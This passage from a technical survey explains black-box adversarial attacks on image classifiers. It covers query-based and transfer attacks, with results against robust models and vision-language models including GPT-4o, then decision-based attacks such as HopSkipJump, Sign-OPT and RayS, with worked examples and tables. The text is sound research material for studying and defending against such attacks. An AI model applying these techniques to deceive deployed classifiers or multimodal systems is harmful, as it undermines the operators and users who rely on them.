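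Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on three undefended networks, with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. The query counts cover successful attacks only:

| Network | Limit | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 100% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 100% | 31 | 1 |
| Inception-v3 | ℓ2, 5 | 92.9% | 1,100 | 385 |
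| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 5 | 99.3% | 616 | 170 |
| VGG-16 | ℓ2, 5 | 99.2% | 377 | 109 |

A median of 1 query means that the stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the images. SignHunter, the next best ℓ∞ attack by mean queries, needed 1.8 to 3 times as many as Square Attack. The gap to ZOO is far larger, but ZOO had the harder task of finding small perturbations. Its perturbations on ImageNet averaged 1.2 in ℓ2 norm, while Square Attack could use up to 5.

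Square Attack needs no gradients, so it can also expose gradient obfuscation, in which a model's gradients mislead attackers even though adversarial examples still exist. For example, Mądry and colleagues had trained their MNIST network against ℓ∞ attacks. Under an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left the network's accuracy at 36.0%, while one run of Square Attack lowered it to 2.4%. Croce and Hein included Square Attack in AutoAttack.

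### Attacking a substitute

A transfer attack moves most of the work to a substitute model, which the attacker can train or download.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained substitutes with very little data. Their target was a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, which returned only labels. They wrote 100 digits by hand, used the target to label them and trained a small network on the results. They then moved each image by 0.1 per pixel in the direction that changed the substitute's score for the image's label fastest, used the target to label the new images and retrained the substitute. Each round doubled the training set, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds.

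The final substitute classified only 67% of test digits correctly, but FGSM examples computed on it with ε = 0.3 fooled the target 78.72% of the time. A substitute that started from 150 MNIST images reached 81.20% accuracy and raised the target's error rate to 84.24%. In a similar experiment with traffic signs, examples from the least accurate of three substitutes transferred at least as well as those from the others. A substitute has to resemble the target near the decision boundary, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of that. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that 800 label queries were enough to make classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of altered inputs.

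After training the substitute, the attacker can alter any number of images without further queries, but success varies widely between targets. When Chen and colleagues used the same method as a baseline for ZOO, its untargeted attacks succeeded on at most 40.6% of MNIST images, even though the substitute had the same architecture as the target.

### Why perturbations carry over

Suppose that the target is the linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 2), and that the attacker's substitute has weights v = (1, −2, 2). The signs agree, so an ℓ∞ attack on the substitute uses the same direction as an attack on the target and loses nothing. In ℓ2, the attacker steps against v, and a step of length r lowers the target's score by

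r · ‖w‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and v. Both vectors have length 3 and the cosine is 8/9, so the step has to be 0.525 long to reach the target's boundary. With the target's own gradient, 0.467 would be enough.

For a deep network, the formula holds approximately for small steps, with gradients in place of the weights. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies the same two factors: how well the substitute's gradient aligns with the target's, and how large the target's gradient is.

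The attacker doesn't know where the target's boundary lies, so a minimum-norm perturbation computed on the substitute can be too small to cross it. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that small perturbations that fooled one ImageNet network transferred poorly to others, while larger ones transferred much better. Untargeted examples computed on one of five networks fooled each of the others on 61% to 95% of 100 images. The typical change was about 23 of the 255 brightness steps, well above a limit of 8/255.

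The same study found that the gradients of different networks were almost orthogonal, with cosines close to zero. This can be consistent with the explanation above, because two random directions in an image with 150,000 values typically have a cosine of only about 0.003. A cosine of 0.03 would also look like zero, but a step in that direction would be about ten times as effective as a random one. Large perturbations also go beyond the region where a single gradient is informative. When Liu and colleagues plotted the networks' decision boundaries around one image, the boundaries were closely aligned.

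Targeted attacks are harder to transfer. With a single substitute, another network gave the chosen label at most 4% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore attacked several substitutes at once by minimising

−log(Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x′)) + λ · d(x, x′)

where pᵢ is substitute i's confidence in the chosen label, the weights αᵢ add up to 1 and d measures the size of the change. A perturbation that works on several networks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. With four substitutes, the fifth network gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the images, although these perturbations were larger still. Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time with smaller changes than before.

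The researchers also sent targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service with different labels and unknown training data. Clarifai gave irrelevant labels to 57% of the examples computed on one network and 76% of those computed on four. The researchers judged that 2% of the first group and 18% of the second received labels close to the target label.

### Transfer to robust models

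Most of these targets had no defence. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested whether newer attacks still work against models trained to resist white-box attacks. It used 5,000 ImageNet images and untargeted attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. It counted an attack as successful whenever it changed the model's original prediction, so the reported success rates are not exactly 1 minus robust accuracy.

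The evaluation began with 13 attacks on two ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and one trained on adversarial examples. Nine were transfer attacks, mostly refinements of repeated gradient-sign steps. Some add momentum or randomly transform the image at each step so that the perturbation fits the substitute less closely. LGV, the strongest of the nine, collects many variants of a substitute by training it further at a high learning rate. Square Attack and SignFlip use only queries. BASES and TREMBA combine substitutes with queries. BASES adjusts the weights of ten substitutes according to the target's responses, while TREMBA uses four substitutes to learn a small space of perturbations, which it then searches with queries.

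All the substitute models were ordinary networks. LGV and TREMBA each succeeded on about 90% of images against the ordinary ResNet-50, and BASES succeeded on 81%. No attack reached 17% against the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

Djilani and colleagues then added a tenth transfer attack and tested nine defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. The strongest was Swin-L, a large transformer whose developers combined adversarial training with extensive pretraining and data augmentation. These are the success rates of four of the attacks, with white-box AutoAttack for comparison:

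| Attack | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| LGV | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| BASES | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| TREMBA | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| Square Attack | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| AutoAttack | 43.84% | 25.98% |

Square Attack did best of the attacks without white-box access, probably because it doesn't depend on a substitute model. The leaderboard's second-ranked model mixes a robust network with an ordinary one. Several transfer attacks unexpectedly fooled it more often than they fooled much older defences, and the researchers hypothesise that this is because its ordinary network resembles the attackers' substitutes.

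The last experiment adapted the attacks by using robust substitutes, which raised success against robust targets by about 6 percentage points on average. Against Swin-L, the success rate of GHOST, a transfer attack that varies the substitute's internal connections, rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. The rate for BASES rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, the best adapted result against this model. Its new substitutes included Swin-B, a smaller version of the target with the same defence, so an attacker without such a similar model might do worse. However, AutoAttack changed twice as many predictions as BASES, so BASES missed many adversarial examples.

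Robust substitutes lowered attack success against the ordinary ResNet-50 by 35 percentage points on average, and the success rate of BASES fell from 81% to 18%. An attacker therefore has to guess whether the target is an ordinary or a robust model.

To explain this, Djilani and colleagues computed the cosine between the loss gradients of substitutes and targets on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust substitutes than with those of ordinary ones, even when the models' architectures and sizes differed greatly. By the formula for linear models, a step computed on a robust substitute should then change a robust target's score more than one computed on an ordinary substitute. But the cosine doesn't measure the size of the target's gradient, so it can't account for the whole difference in success between ordinary and robust targets.

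### Transfer to vision-language models

Researchers have also tried transfer attacks on models that process images and text together. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that transfer improves steadily with the number of substitutes, and claim a success rate above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4o. This doesn't conflict with the low rates on Swin-L, because the targets and tasks differ. A model that answers in free text has no fixed set of labels, so its rate also depends on which answers the evaluator counts as wrong.

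*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) uses a task with clearer outcomes, matching images to captions. Its attack, SimVLA, uses four vision-language models (ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP) as both substitutes and targets. In one comparison involving ALBEF, SimVLA's transfer score for finding the right caption was 57%, compared with 36% to 43% for three earlier attacks. The paper also tests the attack on adversarially trained versions of CLIP, open models such as Qwen2.5-VL and small versions of GPT-5.

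## Finding the decision boundary from labels

An attacker who sees only the predicted label can't estimate a gradient the way ZOO does. In the linear example, the score at the input (0.9, 0.4, 0.5) is 1.4. Raising or lowering the first value by 0.0001 leaves the label positive, so the estimated slope is zero. The same happens with every step shorter than 0.47, the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary. Square Attack's random search fails too, because the label doesn't show whether a new square has moved the image closer to an error. Labels flip only near the boundary, which makes the attacker's objective discontinuous, as *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) points out. Decision-based attackers therefore find the boundary first and take their measurements there.

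### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker starts with an input that the model already gets wrong, however little it resembles the original, and then shrinks the perturbation while keeping the label wrong. For an untargeted attack, the starting point is an image of random pixels, redrawn if it happens to get the original's label. For a targeted attack, it is any image that the model assigns to the target label. Each round then works as follows:

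1. Draw a random direction and scale it to a fraction δ of the current distance from the original.
2. Adjust the step so that the new image is exactly as far from the original as the current one, and query the model.
3. If the label is still wrong, move towards the original by a small fraction ε of the distance, and query again.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise return to the previous one.

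The attacker adjusts δ according to the share of sideways steps that keep the wrong label. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step, about half of the steps should stay on the wrong-label side. A much lower share means that the boundary curves away within the step, so the attacker shortens δ. If the share is close to 50%, the attacker lengthens δ. The attacker adjusts ε by a similar rule, shrinking it towards zero when hardly any inward steps keep the wrong label. The attack stops when ε is close to zero.

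The Boundary Attack's perturbations were about as small as those of white-box attacks. In untargeted attacks, their median ℓ2 size was about 1.7 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.3 and 0.15 for the Carlini–Wagner attack on the same networks (all converted from squared distances per pixel). In targeted attacks, they were somewhat larger than Carlini–Wagner's on all three networks tested.

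The Boundary Attack needed far more computation than the Carlini–Wagner attack. On ResNet-50, it took an average of 1.2 million queries to converge, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. Attackers who only want a convincing image can stop much earlier. In one targeted attack, Brendel and colleagues started from a photograph of a dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, the image clearly showed a cat, with no trace of the dog, but the model still labelled it a dalmatian.

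The Boundary Attack needs many of these queries because it discards the information in rejected steps and draws the next direction at random. Where the boundary is nearly flat, if a step restores the correct label, the opposite step would have led deeper into the wrong-label region, so a rejected step is as informative about the boundary's orientation as an accepted one. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the attack's inefficiency to random sampling that neglects past queries.

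### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used both kinds of answer (they are a different team from the one behind ZOO). Their attack, HopSkipJump, also starts from an input with the wrong label. For untargeted attacks, they blended the original with random noise and increased the share of noise until the label changed. Round t of the ℓ2 version has three steps:

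1. **Find the boundary.** Run a binary search on the straight line between the current image and the original. Query the midpoint, keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat. The result x is the end with the wrong label.
2. **Estimate the gradient direction.** Query 100√t images around x, each a small distance δ away in a random direction, and combine the answers as described below.
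3. **Move.** Take a step in the estimated direction, with a length equal to the current distance from the original divided by √t. If this restores the correct label, halve the step until the label is wrong again.

The attack ends with one more binary search. For the estimate, let φ be +1 if the model gives a wrong label (or the target label, in a targeted attack) and −1 otherwise. With B random directions u₁ to u_B, each of length 1, the estimate is

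v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

The attack reverses the directions that lead out of the wrong-label region, then averages them with the directions that lead into it. The average therefore points into the wrong-label region, roughly at right angles to the boundary.

In the linear example, suppose the attacker starts from (0, 1, 0.3), which has a score of −1.4. The line from there to the original input crosses the boundary at its midpoint, (0.45, 0.7, 0.4), which is 0.55 from the original. For simplicity, suppose the attacker tries three directions from this point, each raising one input value. Raising the first or third value gives a positive label, so the estimate includes those directions in reverse. Raising the second gives a negative label, so that direction is kept as it is. The estimate is therefore proportional to (−1, +1, −1), while the true direction is (−2, +1, −2). The estimate has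 the right signs but not the right relative sizes, and the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.96.

The first step has length 0.55 and takes the attacker to about (0.13, 1, 0.08), after clipping the second value to 1. The line from there back to the original crosses the boundary 0.50 from the original. With the true direction, this distance would have fallen to 0.49. The smallest possible distance is 0.47.

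For an ℓ∞ attack, the attacker uses only the sign of each component of the estimate. The attacker then returns by clipping every value to within a distance c of the original, instead of moving along a straight line, and uses the binary search to find the smallest c that keeps the label wrong.

### The baseline

A binary search never lands exactly on the boundary. HopSkipJump stops slightly on the wrong-label side, so more than half of the nearby queries tend to return +1. If all of them do, the labels give no information about the boundary's orientation. The formula still returns the average of the random directions, which is noise, and the attacker would move in that direction.

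Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the average label φ̄, which they call a baseline:

v = 1/(B − 1) · Σ (φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄) · u_b

If all the labels are +1, every weight is now zero. If 90 of 100 labels are +1 and 10 are −1, the average is 0.8, so the 90 directions get a weight of 0.2 each and the other 10 get −1.8. The weights in each group total 18 in magnitude, so each of the rarer labels counts for more. The subtraction leaves the expected value of the estimate unchanged. A theorem in the paper shows that it lowers the variance whenever the expected label differs from zero by order 1/√B or more. With 100 directions, 1/√B is 0.1, which corresponds to a split of 55 to 45.

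### What the theorems guarantee

The attacker can't see the model's scores, but the theory relies on them. Let S be the highest wrong score minus the true label's score, so that S is zero on the boundary and positive where the label is wrong. The theorem on bias assumes that x lies exactly on the boundary and that the gradient of S changes at a limited rate L nearby. The cosine between the expected estimate and the true gradient is then at least

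1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S(x)‖²)

where d is the number of input values. The bound approaches 1 as δ approaches zero, so in the limit the estimate has no bias in its direction. Because d and δ appear as a product, δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/d for the bound to hold up on larger images. HopSkipJump sets δ to the current distance from the original divided by d.

Such small steps are useful only if x is very close to the boundary, because farther away all the labels come out the same. The binary search therefore continues until the remaining interval is at most d^(−3/2) of its original length. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, that is about one part in 170,000, which takes 18 halvings. The ℓ∞ version uses d^(−2) and takes 24.

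The convergence theorem covers an idealised attack. It assumes two labels, a twice differentiable S whose gradient changes at a limited rate and stays away from zero on the boundary, and an attacker who knows the true gradient. The step length in round t is the current distance divided by t^q, with q strictly between ½ and 1. Let r be the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient. At the nearest point of a smooth boundary, the two are parallel and r is 1. The theorem states that

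0 ≤ 1 − r ≤ c · t^(q−1)

for some constant c. With q = 0.6, lowering this bound to a tenth takes about 300 times as many rounds. It also guarantees only a stationary point, where small movements along the boundary no longer help at first order. A different part of the boundary may be much closer.

The actual attack falls outside these conditions because it uses estimated gradients and its 1/√t rule corresponds to q = ½, which the theorem excludes. Networks built from piecewise linear units also break the smoothness assumptions, because their gradient jumps where two linear regions meet. The evidence for the step rule is therefore mainly experimental. On a CIFAR-10 network, the rule did better than steps that shrank with 1/t, steps in a fixed proportion to the distance, and constant steps of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A grid search over step sizes used more queries at first but eventually converged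 at a similar rate.

### What 1,000 queries buy

On a CIFAR-10 image, the random directions of the first five rounds take

100 · (√1 + √2 + √3 + √4 + √5) ≈ 838 queries

Six binary searches, one at the start of each of the five rounds and one after the last, add 6 × 18 = 108 queries. Checking the label after each step takes at least 5 more. The total is at least 951, which leaves up to 49 of the 1,000 queries for finding a starting point and halving steps where needed. A sixth round would need 245 directions, so 1,000 queries are enough for five rounds, and 5,000 are enough for about 16.

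With so few directions, the estimates are poor. A random direction in d dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πd)) with any fixed direction, which is 0.0144 for d = 3,072. The labels make every contribution point the right way, so in the first round the 100 directions add up to 100 × 0.0144 = 1.44 along the true gradient. At right angles to it, the contributions are random and largely cancel, leaving a length of about √100 = 10. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

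1.44 / √(1.44² + 10²) ≈ 0.14

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derived a general approximation for n directions:

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + π(d − 1)/(2n))

It also gives a cosine of 0.14 here, and 0.21 for the 224 directions of the fifth round. Reaching 0.5 would take about 1,600 directions. These low figures are consistent with the bias theorem, which concerns the average over all possible sets of directions, not the estimate from a single set.

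A direction this inaccurate can still be useful. Suppose that the boundary is flat, that its nearest point is at distance h from the original, and that the attacker is on the boundary at a distance of 10h. The first step is 10h long. Only 1.4h of it leads away from the boundary, and the rest goes sideways, typically at right angles to the attacker's existing sideways offset. Even so, the line back to the original then crosses the boundary at a distance of 5.9h. Starting from 2h, the same procedure would increase the distance to 2.3h, because the sideways movement outweighs the gain. The 400 directions and quarter-length step of round 16 would instead reduce it to 1.9h. This is why the attack needs larger batches and shorter steps as it gets closer.

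### Results on undefended networks

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump in 2019 on ordinary networks, with up to 25,000 queries per image. They used 1,000 correctly classified test images from each of the smaller datasets and 100 from ImageNet. These are the median ℓ2 distances on their ResNets, with the Boundary Attack's result before the slash and HopSkipJump's after it:

| Dataset and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
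|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 2.78 / 0.56 | 2.34 / 0.21 | 0.27 / 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 7.83 / 2.53 | 5.91 / 0.41 | 0.59 / 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 36.86 / 9.75 | 31.95 / 2.30 | 2.71 / 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 87.49 / 71.99 | 82.91 / 38.79 | 40.92 / 10.95 |

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 distance of 0.56 corresponds to a typical change of less than 3 of the 255 brightness steps per value. The Boundary Attack had made little progress by 1,000 queries, but the gap between it and HopSkipJump narrowed as the query budget grew. On MNIST, the two attacks were almost level at 20,000 queries, with median untargeted distances of 1.50 and 1.48. HopSkipJump's main advantage is therefore that it finds small perturbations in fewer queries.

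HopSkipJump's advantage over the Boundary Attack was larger in ℓ∞. With 1,000 queries, about 70% of HopSkipJump's untargeted perturbations on CIFAR-10 stayed within 8/255. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach that rate, but it was designed for ℓ2 distances.

Targeted attacks on ImageNet did much worse. After 1,000 queries, the median distance was 71.99, a typical change of 47 brightness steps per value, which anyone would notice. After 20,000 queries, it was still 7 steps. One reason is the size of the images. With 150,528 input values, the first 100 directions give a cosine of only about 0.02. But untargeted attacks on the same images did far better, so size can't be the whole explanation. The number of labels also seems to matter. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 categories instead of 10, and its targeted median after 1,000 queries was 6.12, compared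 with 2.53 on CIFAR-10.

The starting point may be another reason. An untargeted attacker can start from the original plus noise and accept any wrong label, while a targeted attacker starts from an unrelated photograph of the target category. Chen and colleagues suggest that the search can then get stuck in a poor local minimum, which is consistent with the convergence theorem. They did not test this by comparing different starting images.

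The HopSkipJump paper also compares its results with published figures for white-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack had reached an average targeted distance of 0.33, and HopSkipJump reached a similar median with 5,000 to 10,000 queries. The comparison is rough because it sets an average against a median. On ImageNet, the targeted Carlini–Wagner figure was 0.96. HopSkipJump matched it with 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but only in untargeted attacks, which are easier. Its targeted attacks did not come close within 25,000 queries.

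### Models without useful gradients

Like Square Attack, decision-based attacks can succeed when a defence has made the gradient useless. Brendel and colleagues tested this on networks trained with defensive distillation. FGSM failed completely, but the Boundary Attack succeeded, with a median perturbation about 8% larger than on an ordinary network for MNIST and about 50% larger for CIFAR-10.

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump against three defences on MNIST. They counted an attack as successful if the perturbation had an ℓ∞ norm of at most 0.3 or an ℓ2 norm of at most 3.

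Against defensive distillation, HopSkipJump's ℓ∞ attack succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. Its ℓ2 attack succeeded on 91% with 2,000 queries. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump did about as well as the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Region-based classification is a defence that samples random points in a small cube around the input, classifies each one and outputs the most common label. With 2,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded against it on 82% of images in ℓ∞ and 93% in ℓ2. With larger budgets, it was comparable to a white-box attack designed for randomised defences. HopSkipJump needed a slight change because the random votes made labels near the boundary unreliable. Its binary search stopped much earlier, when the interval had shrunk to 1% of its original size.

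**Adversarial training.** HopSkipJump's ℓ∞ attack succeeded on only 11.0% of images, even with 50,000 queries, against the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples. Repeated gradient-sign steps succeeded on 7.4%. HopSkipJump reduced the network's accuracy to 87.58%, slightly below the more than 89% that Mądry and colleagues had reported against their own strongest attacks.

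Chen and colleagues recommend HopSkipJump as a first check on new defences, partly because it works even on models without gradients. They also tested it on a model that turns each MNIST pixel black or white, depending on whether it exceeds a threshold, and classifies the result with a random forest, a vote among many decision trees. The output of such a model changes only in jumps. With a threshold of 0.1, a small increase in brightness is enough to turn a black pixel white. This version classified 96% of unaltered digits correctly, but with 1,000 queries HopSkipJump found an adversarial perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most 3 for about 96% of images.

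With a threshold of 0.5, most pixels have to change by at least 0.4 to have any effect on the model. Against this model, HopSkipJump needed 3,000 queries to bring the median distance down to 3, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. Neither theorem applies because S has no gradient, but averaging labels over random directions evidently still produced useful directions.

### When labels are noisy

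Some models can give the same input different labels, for instance because a defence adds random noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues simulated this on MNIST by randomly replacing some labels with wrong ones. HopSkipJump's median perturbation was 3.7 times as large with 5% of labels replaced as with none, and 6 times as large with 10%.

Wrong labels affect the binary search much more than the estimate of the gradient direction. One wrong label sends the search into the half of the interval that doesn't contain the boundary, and it can't return to the other half. The earlier this happens, the further from the boundary the search ends up. On an MNIST image a search takes about 15 queries, so with 5% of labels replaced, more than half of all searches contain at least one error. In the gradient estimate, replacing 5% of the labels shortens the useful part of the sum by 10%, and sampling about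 23% more directions would make up for that.

Random changes to the input interfere more with the estimate. Close to the boundary, a model that makes such changes may return either label with nearly equal probability, and HopSkipJump's tiny step δ hardly changes the odds. PopSkipJump, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built on HopSkipJump, therefore uses much larger steps, about 1,700 times as large on a CIFAR-10 image. On models without noise, they found that varying δ over several orders of magnitude made little difference to the final result, so the very small steps that the bias theorem calls for seem unnecessary in practice.

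PopSkipJump also replaces the binary search. It models the probability of the correct label along the line as an S-shaped curve whose position, steepness and noise level are unknown, and chooses each query to provide as much information as possible about these three values. From the fitted curve, the attacker calculates how many directions are needed to match HopSkipJump's expected cosine on a model without noise. The search ends when further queries would outnumber the queries they save in the next estimate.

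PopSkipJump was tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models that randomly switched off units, added Gaussian noise to the input, or cropped and resized the image. After the same number of rounds, it found perturbations about as small as those HopSkipJump found on the same models without noise. The randomness increased the number of queries the attack needed, which could reach a million at high noise levels, but it hardly moved the boundary. Such a defence may still help if the operator limits the number of queries.

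### Estimating in fewer dimensions

The approximation for the cosine depends almost entirely on the ratio of n to d, so an attacker can save queries by searching a smaller space instead of using more directions. The survey *Back in Black* (Mahmood et al., 2021) describes two successors that keep HopSkipJump's three steps but draw the random directions differently. QEBA takes them from a smaller set of patterns, such as those with only low spatial frequencies, which vary smoothly across the image. NonLinear-BA uses a generative network to turn a short list of random numbers into a full-size direction. The version of NonLinear-BA that uses a generative adversarial network stopped improving early when the gradients had complex patterns.

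Suppose the attacker draws patterns of 56 by 56 pixels and enlarges them to 224 by 224. This cuts the number of dimensions from 150,528 to 9,408, a factor of 16, and makes the cosine within the smaller space about 4 times as high. However, the attacker loses whatever part of the gradient lies outside that space. A randomly chosen space of this size would contain about a quarter of the gradient's length, which would cancel the gain. The method therefore saves queries only if the model's gradients are concentrated in smooth patterns.

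Xu and colleagues ran HopSkipJump and many later attacks against two undefended networks, Inception-v4 and a Swin transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks. It includes GeoDA, which estimates the boundary's orientation in a similar way but treats the boundary as flat. GeoDA therefore moves from the original image straight along the estimated direction until the label changes.

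| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| GeoDA | 20.12 | 9.69 | 36.92 | 19.12 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |

QEBA's perturbations were smaller than HopSkipJump's at every budget in the comparison. In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, its mean perturbation was 9.25 on Inception-v4 and 8.91 on Swin, compared with 19.52 and 12.75 for HopSkipJump. GeoDA's shortcut helped with small budgets, but on Swin HopSkipJump had overtaken it by 4,000 queries. These means are not comparable with the medians from 2019, because a few difficult images can raise a mean considerably and the networks are different.

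## Searching for the shortest direction to the boundary

Some decision-based attacks search outward from the original image instead of moving along the decision boundary as HopSkipJump does. The attacker picks a direction, measures how far the image must move in that direction before its label changes, and looks for the direction with the shortest distance. Unlike the label, this distance usually changes gradually with direction, so an attacker who sees only labels can still follow its slope or compare two directions.

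This example uses a linear model with four input pixels and weights (−3, −1, 1, 2), and ignores the limits on pixel values. The original image has a score of 0.7, and the label changes when the score falls below zero.

### A distance for every direction

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, introduced this approach as the Opt attack. For an image x and a direction θ, they define

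g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which x + λ · θ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label

and then minimise g. In a targeted attack, the label has to be the target instead. Since θ is divided by its own length, only its direction matters, and λ is an ℓ2 distance. In the example, g is 1.4 for the direction (1, 1, 1, 1). The shortest possible distance is 0.7/√15 ≈ 0.18, in the direction opposite to the weights.

To measure g for the first time, the attacker takes equal steps along the direction until the label changes, then runs a binary search between the last two points. Later measurements start from the previous distance and move by 1% at a time until they have the boundary between them. The attacker estimates the slope of g from a random vector u:

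(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β · u

with β = 0.005, and averages 20 such estimates. Every distance in the formula needs its own search.

The convergence theorem assumes that the gradient of g changes at a limited rate and that the attacker measures g accurately enough. Under these assumptions, the number of rounds needed to bring the average squared gradient below δ² grows at most in proportion to d/δ², where d is the number of input values. As with HopSkipJump, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point.

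In untargeted attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, Opt reached an average ℓ2 distance of 3.11 after about 237,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 3.77 after 261,000. Opt needs no gradient from the model, so Cheng and colleagues could also attack gradient-boosted decision trees, using up to 30,000 queries.

### One query instead of a search

Opt uses most of its queries to measure how much the distance to the boundary changes when the direction changes. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) finds only whether the distance grows or shrinks. The attacker moves the old distance from the original input in the new direction and queries the model once. If the model returns a wrong label, the boundary is closer in the new direction.

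In the example, the old distance is 1.4. At that distance along (1.1, 1, 1, 1), the score is −0.19 and the label has changed, so this direction is better. Along (1, 1, 1, 1.1), the score is 0.15 and the label has not changed, so this direction is worse. Opt would have searched for the distance to the boundary in both directions and found 1.10 and 1.80.

Sign-OPT tries 200 random changes to the direction θ per round, adds up those that shorten the distance and subtracts those that lengthen it. It then moves θ along the total, using a line search to choose the step length. HopSkipJump also gets one yes-or-no answer per random direction. Cheng and colleagues found that the two attacks used similar numbers of queries. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, while Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller perturbation.

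These are the success rates of untargeted ℓ2 attacks on 100 images per dataset, with Opt before the slash and Sign-OPT after it:

| Model and ℓ2 limit | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, 1.5 | 3% / 46% (4,000 queries) | 18% / 84% (8,000) | 36% / 94% (14,000) |
| CIFAR-10 network, 0.5 | 37% / 73% (4,000) | 53% / 90% (8,000) | 61% / 95% (12,000) |
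| ResNet-50, 3.0 | 2% / 8% (4,000) | 14% / 50% (30,000) | 34% / 90% (160,000) |

The theory says less about Sign-OPT than these results do. It assumes that g is smooth, that its gradient is bounded and that the noise in the estimates is symmetric with a single peak. The expected length of the gradient after T rounds with Q random changes each is then at most of the order

√(d/T) + d/√Q

Running more rounds shrinks only the first term. For a CIFAR-10 image with Q = 200 random changes per round, the second term stays at about 217, and reducing it to 1 would take more than 9 million changes per round. In the experiments, Q affected the attack's speed but not the final distance.

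### Directions made of +1 and −1

Opt and Sign-OPT minimise an ℓ2 distance. Under an ℓ∞ limit, successful perturbations usually change every value by the full amount, which Square Attack also exploits. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, therefore considered only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. There are still 2^d of them, but the attacker no longer has to estimate a gradient. The search works as follows:

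1. Start with the direction that is +1 everywhere.
2. Cut the direction into two blocks and flip all the signs in one of them.
3. Query the model at the shortest distance found so far, along the new direction. If the label is still correct, discard the new direction.
4. If the label is wrong, find the boundary with a binary search and keep the new direction.
5. After trying every block, cut each one in half and repeat.

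The published algorithm also has an opening round that flips every sign at once. The search stops when the distance is within the limit or the queries run out.

In the example, changing each pixel by r along (1, 1, 1, 1), an ℓ∞ distance of r, changes the score by r(−3 − 1 + 1 + 2) = −r, so the label changes at r = 0.7. Flipping the signs in the first half gives (−1, −1, 1, 1), which raises the score by 7r and never reaches the boundary. The search discards this direction after one query at 0.7. Flipping the signs in the second half instead gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which lowers the score by 7r, so the query at 0.7 returns a wrong label and the binary search finds the boundary at 0.1.

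The blocks now contain one pixel each. Flipping any single sign of (1, 1, −1, −1) leaves the label correct at distance 0.1, so the attacker discards all four changes after one query each. The original direction is the best one, since 0.1 is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

Large blocks worked well here because neighbouring weights had the same sign. If the weights were (−3, 1, −1, 2) instead, flipping the second half would reduce the distance only from 0.7 to 0.23, and the attacker would need two more successful flips, each with its own binary search, to reach 0.1.

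Chen and Gu prove that, given enough queries, a version that flips one sign at a time ends at a direction that no single flip can improve, though flipping two signs together might. The quick check in step 3 assumes that each ray crosses the boundary only once. If a ray enters and leaves a wrong-label region before the distance tested, the attacker discards a better direction.

With 10,000 queries per image and 1,000 images per model, untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on undefended models had these success rates:

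| Model and ℓ∞ limit | Opt | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
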